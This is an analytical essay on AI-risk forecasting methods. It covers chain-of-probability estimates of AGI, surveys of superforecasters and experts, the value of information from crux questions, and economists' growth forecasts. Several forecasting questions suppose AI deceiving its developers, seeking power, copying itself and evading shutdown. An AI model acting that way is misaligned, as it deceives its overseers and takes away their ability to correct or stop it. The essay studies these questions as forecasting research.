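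This answers the general charge, but their figures for cost and production still have problems. To estimate running costs, they assume that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Matching that on 2023 chips would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so costs must fall by about five orders of magnitude to meet their threshold of $25 an hour. They then combine ten equally likely values for how much computation AGI needs with five possible levels of chip performance. This grid is coarse, and combinations that come out at exactly $25 an hour account for nearly 10% of the probability. They count these as failures in the published 16% estimate for this step. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to about 25%, and the final answer to 0.6%.

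The paper's estimate for the production step also seems only partly conditional on the cost step. In over 60% of the cases in which AGI is cheap enough, it needs 10¹⁶ operations a second or fewer. By the paper's estimates, if chips improve 100-fold, such AI could do a tenth of the world's work with about 300,000 silicon wafers. The paper puts the chance of production on that scale at between 86% and 98%. But its 46% estimate for the production step treats needs from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion as equally likely. Training the AI could take many more wafers than running it, which would justify some of this range. Otherwise, the paper makes the mistake it warns against, which is failing to condition fully on the earlier steps.

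Progress since 2023 casts the most doubt on the cost estimate. Companies sell AI that can complete software tasks lasting hours for a tiny fraction of $250,000 an hour, so that kind of work evidently takes far fewer than 10²⁰ operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold fall would take four and a half years. However, the trend describes scores that AI has already reached, and the first AI able to do every job could be expensive.

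Money has also been easier to find than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They thought it might be "wildly difficult" for one company to raise $100 billion for AGI. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, though not all of it is for AI.

Their other figures have held up better. In a proof of concept described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the world would need about 40 million robots a year, so their 60% for robots still seems reasonable. The evidence on learning is mixed, because AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt in moments. They expected this, and doubted it would carry over to jobs where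 practice takes real time. On regulation, the American suspension of two Anthropic models and the company's own six-week delay were much too short to determine what happens by 2043.

If a reader now gives 90% for algorithms, 70% each for learning, cost and robots, and 75% for production, and leaves the other five steps unchanged, the product is 8.7%, more than 20 times the original. That is still well below the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the LEAP experts' medians. LEAP's looser definition accounts for some of the difference, and timing may account for more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if AGI comes by 2043, it will come near the end of that period, leaving almost 20 years in which a war or pandemic could intervene. They advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to cut the chances of derailment substantially. Fast progress would therefore raise nearly every number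 in the table at once.

### When the typical answer is far below the average

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, argues that because each probability in a chain is uncertain, low-risk futures are more likely than people realize. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AGI would be invented. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. When asked for that chance directly, they gave 23.2% on average.

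Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans see no sign of alien civilizations. For each question separately, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the chosen answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates offers their geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale), 1.6%, as the best estimate of the risk.

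A smaller example with three steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, shows why the figures differ so much.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |

Half the cases give a product below 1%, and the geometric mean is 2.7%. The ordinary average is higher, at 12.5%, because one case in eight is very dangerous. The product is high only when every number in the chain is high.

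Bates is right that the typical case can be much safer than the average suggests, and this matters to a funder who could find out which case is real. But someone who has to bet before finding out should use 12.5%, because by the law of total probability the overall chance is the ordinary average of the chances in each case. For the same reason, the 1.6% fairly describes a typical simulated world but is not the probability of catastrophe.

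Commenters on Froolow's forum version of the essay debated whether geometric averages might be appropriate anyway. Some people favor using the geometric mean of odds to combine forecasts from equally reliable forecasters, though Ord and others have objected. That rule suits Bates's simulations poorly because each simulation combines answers from up to six people and may not represent what anyone believes.

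The stitching also removes the correlations between each person's answers, a weakness that Bates admits. Suppose that half of respondents are optimists who say 10% at all three steps, and the other half are pessimists who say 90%. Mixing their answers produces the table above, with an average of 12.5%. Keeping each person's answers together gives 0.1% for the optimists and 72.9% for the pessimists, an average of 36.5%. Real respondents are surely less divided, but someone who expects alignment to be hard probably also expects a misaligned AI to be hard to stop.

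### What a sound chain needs

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers. The surveys fit this claim. The product of the stage probabilities was lower than the direct answer for the superforecasters, for Bates's respondents as a whole, and for the 14 who considered themselves experts (29.6% against 39.1%). These comparisons don't show which answer is closer to the truth, and the laboratory evidence on decomposition can't settle that question for events like these.

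Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, arguing that people have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain, and that building a model forces them to think through the steps. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, chose in advance the probability that would justify signing up, and would have signed up if the estimate had reached it. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a direct guess can hide this.

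Chains also let people reuse each other's work. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organizes its evidence under claims that closely follow Carlsmith's premises. A reader who trusts the superforecasters on whether dangerous AI will be built, but trusts Carlsmith on what would happen next, can multiply 42% by 25% and get about 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published a spreadsheet for this, and suggest setting any step that seems unnecessary to 100%. But anyone who borrows a number must also accept its condition. The superforecasters' 5% for premise 5 assumes that AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, so it would mean something quite different in a chain without that step.

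This suggests some rules for anyone building a chain. Each step should be necessary for the outcome. If one isn't, the builder should estimate the probability of reaching the outcome without it and add that to the total. Before giving each probability, forecasters should describe the world in which the earlier steps have happened, and they should be willing to answer 99% if they believe it. They should also estimate the outcome directly, and again using a chain of things that must go right to avoid it. If a forecaster gets 1% from one method and 20% from another, they should work out which steps cause the difference before publishing either number.

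When one uncertainty affects most of the steps, it is better to split the forecast on that uncertainty first. Good Judgment could ask each superforecaster how likely alignment is to be hard, then ask for the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 if it is hard and if it is easy. This would add only a few questions per forecaster, and nobody would have to track the correlation between the steps in their head.

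## Which events would change forecasters' minds about AI risk?

Forecasters can split a forecast on its most important uncertainty only if they know which uncertainty that is. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out by asking people what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected events that might do so and measured how much difference each would make.

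A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events that might happen before some distant outcome, with the outcome's probability at the end of each branch. In this study, the outcome was AI causing human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The study had four steps.

1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then usually named an event that was at least 10% likely by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Supposing that event had happened, they named another for about 2050 and a third for about 2070.
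2. Staff turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee worried about AI locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life. The resulting question asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have frozen the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, kept 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election, or done other harm on a similar scale.
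3. Eight superforecasters gave snap judgments, spending about a minute on each question. Using these, and rankings by colleagues who stood in for worried experts, the institute chose 11 of the 75 for a fuller survey. It later restored two that it had dropped.
4. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, giving the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Separately, 11 experts worried about AI each answered three or six of the questions.

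The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was about 17%.

### How to calculate value of information

A question's value of information depends on how far each possible answer would move a person's forecast, and on how likely each answer is. Let U be extinction and C the event in question. The forecaster states P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and the law of total probability then gives P(U | not C). The formula is

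value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. When a forecast of a yes-or-no outcome moves from p to q,

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

D is zero if the forecast doesn't change, and it grows as the forecast moves further in either direction. A consistent forecaster's possible increases and decreases cancel out on average, but they don't cancel in the value of information, because it measures the size of each move regardless of direction.

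The most informative possible question is whether U itself will happen. Its value is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), where p is the current forecast probability of U. This maximum is small for someone who is already almost sure of the outcome. Dividing a question's value by it gives the question's percentage of maximum, which can be compared across people who start from very different forecasts.

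Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5%. An event with a 20% chance would raise the risk to 13% if it happened, and the risk would fall to 3% if it didn't. The value of information is

0.2 × 0.04768 + 0.8 × 0.00488 = 0.01344.

The maximum for someone at 5% is 0.1985, so the question scores 0.01344 / 0.1985, or 6.8% of the maximum.

A more dramatic event might raise the same forecaster's estimate of the risk from 5% to 50% but have only a 0.1% chance of happening. A question about this event scores only 0.4%. The event would be about 17 times as informative as the first if it happened, but it is 200 times less likely, and if it doesn't happen, the forecast only falls from 5% to 4.95%.

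Whether an event counts as unlikely depends on how low the forecaster's initial estimate of the risk is. One superforecaster gave the question about frozen assets and blocked voters a 0.5% chance of resolving yes, but a yes would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. For this person the question scored 25% of the maximum, because half of the 0.1% total risk lay in futures where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

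### Harms and drivers

These are the average scores for some of the questions, as percentages of the maximum.

| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the global response does little to prevent a repeat (by 2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of assets, voting or other basics (by 2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years (to 2030) | 1.68% | 0.64% |
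| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power (by 2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI investment is high but safety indicators are poor (by 2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI exists that appears to be aligned (by 2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence (by 2040) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Restrictions on compute | 0.13% | not asked |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about harm that AI had actually done, but questions about drivers varied in how informative they were. They learned almost nothing from the one about restrictions on compute, while the one about revenue from deep learning was the third most informative of all 23, ahead of one about an AI deceiving its developers in a costly incident (0.98%). None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

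Compute restrictions could also get a low score even if superforecasters expect them to help, because the benefit of the restrictions and the bad news implied by their adoption might cancel out. This is Hickman's objection to policy questions.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate of the risk about 1.5-fold, presumably because they imagine that AGI exists but nobody has managed to align it. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

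The averages depend heavily on a few people. The 3.55% average for the question about assets and voting includes the superforecaster who scored it at 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The top question also ranks first because of one person's strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but one person's answer isn't enough to estimate the size of that faction.

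### Were the interviews worth the trouble?

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was 11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

The ninefold advantage shrinks to about sixfold without the one 25% score. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions, because the institute had screened them partly for how informative they seemed but chose the platform questions mainly for popularity. To check the effect of screening, it kept two interview questions picked at random from those ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, averaging 0.14%, close to the 0.12% average for the ten platform questions. The screening may therefore explain much of the advantage.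 However, the question that eventually ranked highest had been rejected in the screening.

Snap judgments were even worse at predicting which questions experts would find informative. For questions resolving by 2030, the rankings by the experts' stand-ins correlated negatively with the experts' own scores, and the question the experts scored as second most informative was one of the two picked at random from the bottom half.

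With seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts per question, a repeat of the study could easily produce a different order. Some forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, rating extinction together with the event as more likely than extinction overall, and were asked to revise them. It also took 24 interviews and months of question writing to produce a handful of good questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

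### Skeptics and worried experts work together

The eight superforecasters had already debated AI risk in the institute's adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this group.

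Participants debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, where each had to summarize the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

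The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but only partly because of the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Another had moved some probability to an AI takeover that wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the definition.

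The definition doesn't explain most of the gap, though. When participants forecast the chance that AI would kill over 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

### The best cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view or narrow a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues started with about 250 ideas for cruxes and chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

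For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament would by then put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would have halved their estimates. This seems sensible for someone who trusts those people, but it leaves open what would change the superforecasters' or the researchers' minds.

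The groups' other leading cruxes were quite different. Skeptics would learn from progress in technologies that could kill everyone, and from an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. The concerned group would learn from a war between major powers or a theoretical solution to alignment. The median person in each group would learn nothing from the answers to six questions, including whether the US would require testing of AI systems before release.

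The question that would most reduce disagreement between the groups was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with Blake and Yael (both aliases), the median pair of participants on this question.

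| | Chance of this finding | Risk now | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 percentage points apart. The finding would *widen* the gap to 30.3 points, and its absence would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's two probabilities for the finding into one of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

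0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

or about one point less than now. (On the study's own measure, which is logarithmic, the question closes 5.35% of the disagreement, which the study reports as 1.2 points.)

Even this small gain exists only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5% but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%, because Blake thinks Yael will probably see the reassuring result. A crux can close a gap only if both sides agree on what the event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. In an invented example from the study, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if a certain event happened and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the event a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happens would end almost all of their disagreement.

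Some events would greatly worry skeptics but hardly count as cruxes because skeptics think them so unlikely. The study calls these red flags. One was a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. The median skeptic gave this about a 0.25% chance, but would put the risk of catastrophe at 1.3% if it happened, more than ten times as high as before. A government deciding when to act might care more about red flags than about the questions with the best scores.

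The concerned group's answers on the same subject show how unstable quick conditional forecasts can be. Their median estimate of the risk after such incidents was 37% in the ten-minute version, up from a starting point of 25%, but only 17% in the hour-long version. With more time, participants may have given more weight to how governments would respond. Differences in wording may also have contributed.

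### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median answers were much closer over the long run.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

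(The skeptics' first three figures sum to more than their overall 30% because each is a separate median.)

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, highlights the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The skeptics and the concerned group gave similar totals but worried about different outcomes. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.02%. For a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, the skeptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%. There is no evidence that anyone can forecast this far ahead.

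Both groups expected AI to surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people would choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

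### Poor questions or a deep disagreement?

Some updates are small because the forecaster's starting probability is low. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%. The percentage of maximum adjusts for low starting points, but the median scores for questions due by 2030 were still below 3% in both groups.

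Better questions would probably have helped. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of this scored zero for the median person in each group. One participant explained that the tendency wouldn't be difficult to demonstrate. The 2030 deadline also made the questions less informative. In the conditional trees study, experts found questions about 2040 to 2070 about nine times as informative as those about 2030 (p = .043), and the concerned group's best question in the collaboration was about explosive economic growth by 2070.

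The collaboration also asked about events only one at a time, and several together might change forecasts more. McCaslin and colleagues tested this with seven superforecasters, who considered every combination of four events: the two at the top of the earlier table, a costly AI shut down for seeking power, and experts agreeing that small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. (Their average had been 0.25% in the main survey, before two of them raised their estimates sharply.) That is still below the 17% that the worried experts gave without assuming any of these events.

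The conditional forecasts are the best evidence that the disagreement is deep. If METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. If the groups disagreed only about whether AI would gain these abilities, the two figures would be about the same. The gap doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding either, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Skeptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began with the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

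Finishing such a project with unchanged views isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their own collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The participants in the AI project also had to stop years before most of their questions could be answered. It remains to be seen whether they will update as they predicted once the answers are known.

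No single event by 2030 seems likely to settle the argument. Individuals' best cruxes varied widely, and there was no neglected question on which everyone's forecast depended. The median participant's own best question scored 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because picking each person's top score out of more than 30 rough answers favors scores that are inflated by chance.

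The institute could learn more by choosing conditions closer to the catastrophe. It could ask both groups for the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future by 2050. If the skeptics' answer rose nearly to the concerned group's, the two groups would mainly disagree about when AI will gain that much power. If it stayed near 1%, they would disagree about what AI would do with that power, and better evidence about timing would do little to bring their forecasts closer.

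## Do experts disagree about AI progress or about its effects?

Economists who forecast ordinary growth for the next few decades may have different reasons. One may doubt that AI will improve much, while another expects very capable AI but thinks businesses will take a generation to use it well. If a researcher asks only for a growth rate, both may say 2.5%. The participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly agreed that AI would surpass people this century but disagreed about what it would do after that. Karger and colleagues designed their survey partly to find out whether economic forecasters disagree in the same way.

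Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected three things from each participant:

- an unconditional forecast of growth, employment and other economic measures
- forecasts of the same measures assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030
- a probability for each of those scenarios.

The researchers also asked about six policies. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished, and after checking credentials the researchers kept 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Superforecasters and members of the public also took part. Only two of the economists came from the group invited for being well known, which included Nobel laureates.

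### Growth under three scenarios

In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how fast businesses would adopt it.

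These are the economists' answers. The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians.

| Scenario | Chance | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | Yearly growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unconditional | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Weighting the scenario forecasts for 2045–49 by their probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6%,

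which is close to the 2.5% that economists gave directly. For 2025–29, both methods give 2.5%. Letting people revise inconsistent answers made little difference to the group figures. The fit is looser for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, where the scenarios imply 57.6% and the direct forecast is 58.3%. Medians don't have to add up, so neither gap is evidence of a mistake.

On average, economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, yet they expected growth to stay close to its recent rate of 2.4%. These views are consistent because, in their scenario forecasts, even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28%, and reducing the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, would raise their weighted forecast for 2045–49 by only 0.15 percentage points.

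In their written explanations, economists most often pointed to slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to measurably raise productivity. Economists also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even one extra percentage point of annual growth would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

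Other groups expected higher growth if AI progress is rapid. In that case, the median forecast for 2045–49 was 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. All three are far below the 30% that some writers on transformative AI have discussed.

The difference between forecasts for two AI scenarios isn't purely the effect of AI. Economists expected 55% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 59.2% after slow progress. Karger and colleagues convert this 4.2-point difference into roughly 10 million jobs lost to AI, but they acknowledge that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too.

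### Splitting up the disagreement

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in the 2025 post *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth* that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ about how capable AI will become, but broadly agree about how fast businesses adopt new technology and how well AI can replace human work.

Some published research fits the view that experts disagree about AI progress rather than its effects. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, but he is writing about AI that can profitably take over a small share of today's tasks. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth keeps accelerating, and those models include AI that automates both production and research. All three could agree about what each kind of AI would do.

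Karger and colleagues tested the claim with a variance decomposition, which splits up the spread in a group's answers rather than the forecast itself. Imagine picking a forecaster at random, then picking a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, then drawing a growth rate from the range that the forecaster thinks possible in that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a wide spread of growth rates. Let Y be the growth rate, S the scenario and F the forecaster, and write E for an average and V for a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The total variance has four parts:

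V(Y) = E[V(Y | S, F)] + E[V(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[V(E[Y | S] | F)] + V(E[E[Y | S] | F]).

In order, they measure:

1. how unsure each forecaster is about growth within a scenario
2. how far forecasters' expected growth rates differ within the same scenario, which is disagreement about effects
3. how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen
4. how far forecasters differ on the probability of each scenario, which is disagreement about pace.

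Karger and colleagues used two scenarios here, rapid progress and everything else. In that case the fourth part simplifies to

disagreement about pace = (growth if rapid − growth if not)² × variance of the forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress,

where both growth rates are averages for the whole group.

Their paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance, and expects 6% and 2.4%. A random draw that lands in the rapid scenario is four times as likely to come from A as from B, so average growth there is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. The same reasoning gives 2.24% for the other scenario. The two probabilities each lie 15 points from their average of 25%, so disagreement about pace contributes

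(7.6 − 2.24)² × 0.15² = 0.65.

For disagreement about effects, the variance between A's and B's expected growth rates is 0.64 in the rapid scenario and 0.038 in the other. Weighting these by the scenarios' overall probabilities gives

0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 = 0.19.

If A's and B's growth forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 in the other, the total variance is 6.05. Disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 11% of that variance, disagreement about its effects for 3%, and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the remaining 86%. A and B therefore disagree mainly about AI progress, as Cunningham would expect.

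The real forecasters were different. This is how the variance in their forecasts of growth for 2025–29 divides up.

| Group | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 85.2% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 88.7% | 10.8% | 0.5% |
| General public | 81.8% | 17.5% | 0.8% |

Among economists, disagreement about effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about pace, though both were small compared with each economist's own uncertainty. Pooling the economists with the AI experts hardly changes the result (15.5% for effects and 0.4% for pace). The calculation leaves out people who gave mutually inconsistent answers, who made up 22% of the AI experts and 38% of the public on this question.

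In February 2026, LEAP's panelists answered a shorter version of the survey, and their answers support the same conclusion. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance, and the median economist gave it 20%. If rapid progress happened, the computer scientists expected growth of 5.0% for 2025–29, while the economists expected 3.0%. The computer scientists' unconditional forecast was also higher, at 3.0% against 2.5%. Greater confidence in rapid progress can't explain that difference, because the computer scientists thought it less likely than the economists did.

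LEAP's economists also differed from the economists in the main survey. Their median probability of rapid progress was twice as high, and their unconditional growth forecast for 2045–49 was 3.0% rather than 2.5%. Replacing the main survey's scenario probabilities with LEAP's raises the weighted sum above only from 2.6% to 2.7%. Replacing only the growth forecasts for each scenario raises it to 3.1%. So most of the difference between the two groups comes from what they expect AI to do to the economy.

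### What counts as an effect

Differing views on the pace of AI progress explain little of economists' disagreement about growth, partly because economists expect pace to have little effect on growth. An economist at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20%. If both expect rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, this difference moves their overall forecasts only 0.13 points apart. By contrast, the middle half of economists' forecasts for growth *under* rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

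If economists instead expected rapid progress to add about seven percentage points to growth, the same spread of probabilities would contribute as much variance as their disagreement about effects does now. Cunningham's claim could therefore be true of people who expect AI to transform the economy, though it is false of the economists in this survey. The survey page also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept forecasts too close to the historical trend.

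The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about effects. The researchers combined slow and moderate progress into one "not rapid" case because they had asked for a range of outcomes only in the unconditional and rapid cases. An economist who expects slow progress will therefore have a different growth rate in mind for "not rapid" than one who expects moderate progress. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%, but moderate progress adds only 0.6 points to their growth forecasts for 2025–29. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that one or two percentage points of the variance should move from effects to progress, which would still leave disagreement about effects several times larger.

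The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who assume rapid progress until 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2050. In economists' forecasts of labor force participation, the share of the variance attributed to disagreement about effects rises from 12% for 2030 to 40% for 2050. Some of this increase is probably disagreement about how AI will develop after 2030, which the method can't separate from disagreement about its effects.

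Participants may also have pictured different AI in 2030 itself. Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, and someone could choose "rapid" while expecting clumsy robots. One person might imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid, and another AI far beyond that level. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences would weaken their case against Cunningham. They think the problem is limited because most participants who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This shared pattern is some reassurance about the mix of abilities, but it is less informative about how far beyond the threshold participants were looking.

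### Anthropic's staff and the public

A survey by Anthropic seems at first to support Cunningham. In August 2026 the company asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by then.

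The groups differed much less in how they connected AI to unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, adds that the two groups have similar views of what AI can do today. According to the summary, the researchers think staff and the public have different experience of AI, and doubt that they have different theories of the labor market.

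This is weaker evidence than a conditional forecast would be. Sacher and colleagues compared different people, rather than asking a nurse, for example, to suppose that AI could do 80% of a nurse's work and then forecast unemployment. People who expect AI to take over their own jobs may differ from everyone else in other ways, such as working in software. The same answer can also mean different things, since a programmer at Anthropic who expects AI to do most of their work may not think that most Americans are in the same position. The similar link also concerns only unemployment, while the main dispute between Cunningham and Karger and colleagues is also about growth.

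The two groups disagreed substantially about productivity. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median result for growth in 2030 was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff. PyTorchKR reports that beliefs about time savings contributed most to this gap. These beliefs are hard to classify as being about AI or about its effects, because the time saved depends on both how good AI is and how well people use it. The model can't settle this either if it applies the same equations to everyone's answers, because its results then can't show whether people disagree about the equations.

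The 5.4% is also much higher than people's direct forecasts of growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public forecast 2.4% a year for 2025–29, and only 3.5% assuming rapid AI progress. The samples and periods differ, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave inputs that implied much faster change than their direct answers did.

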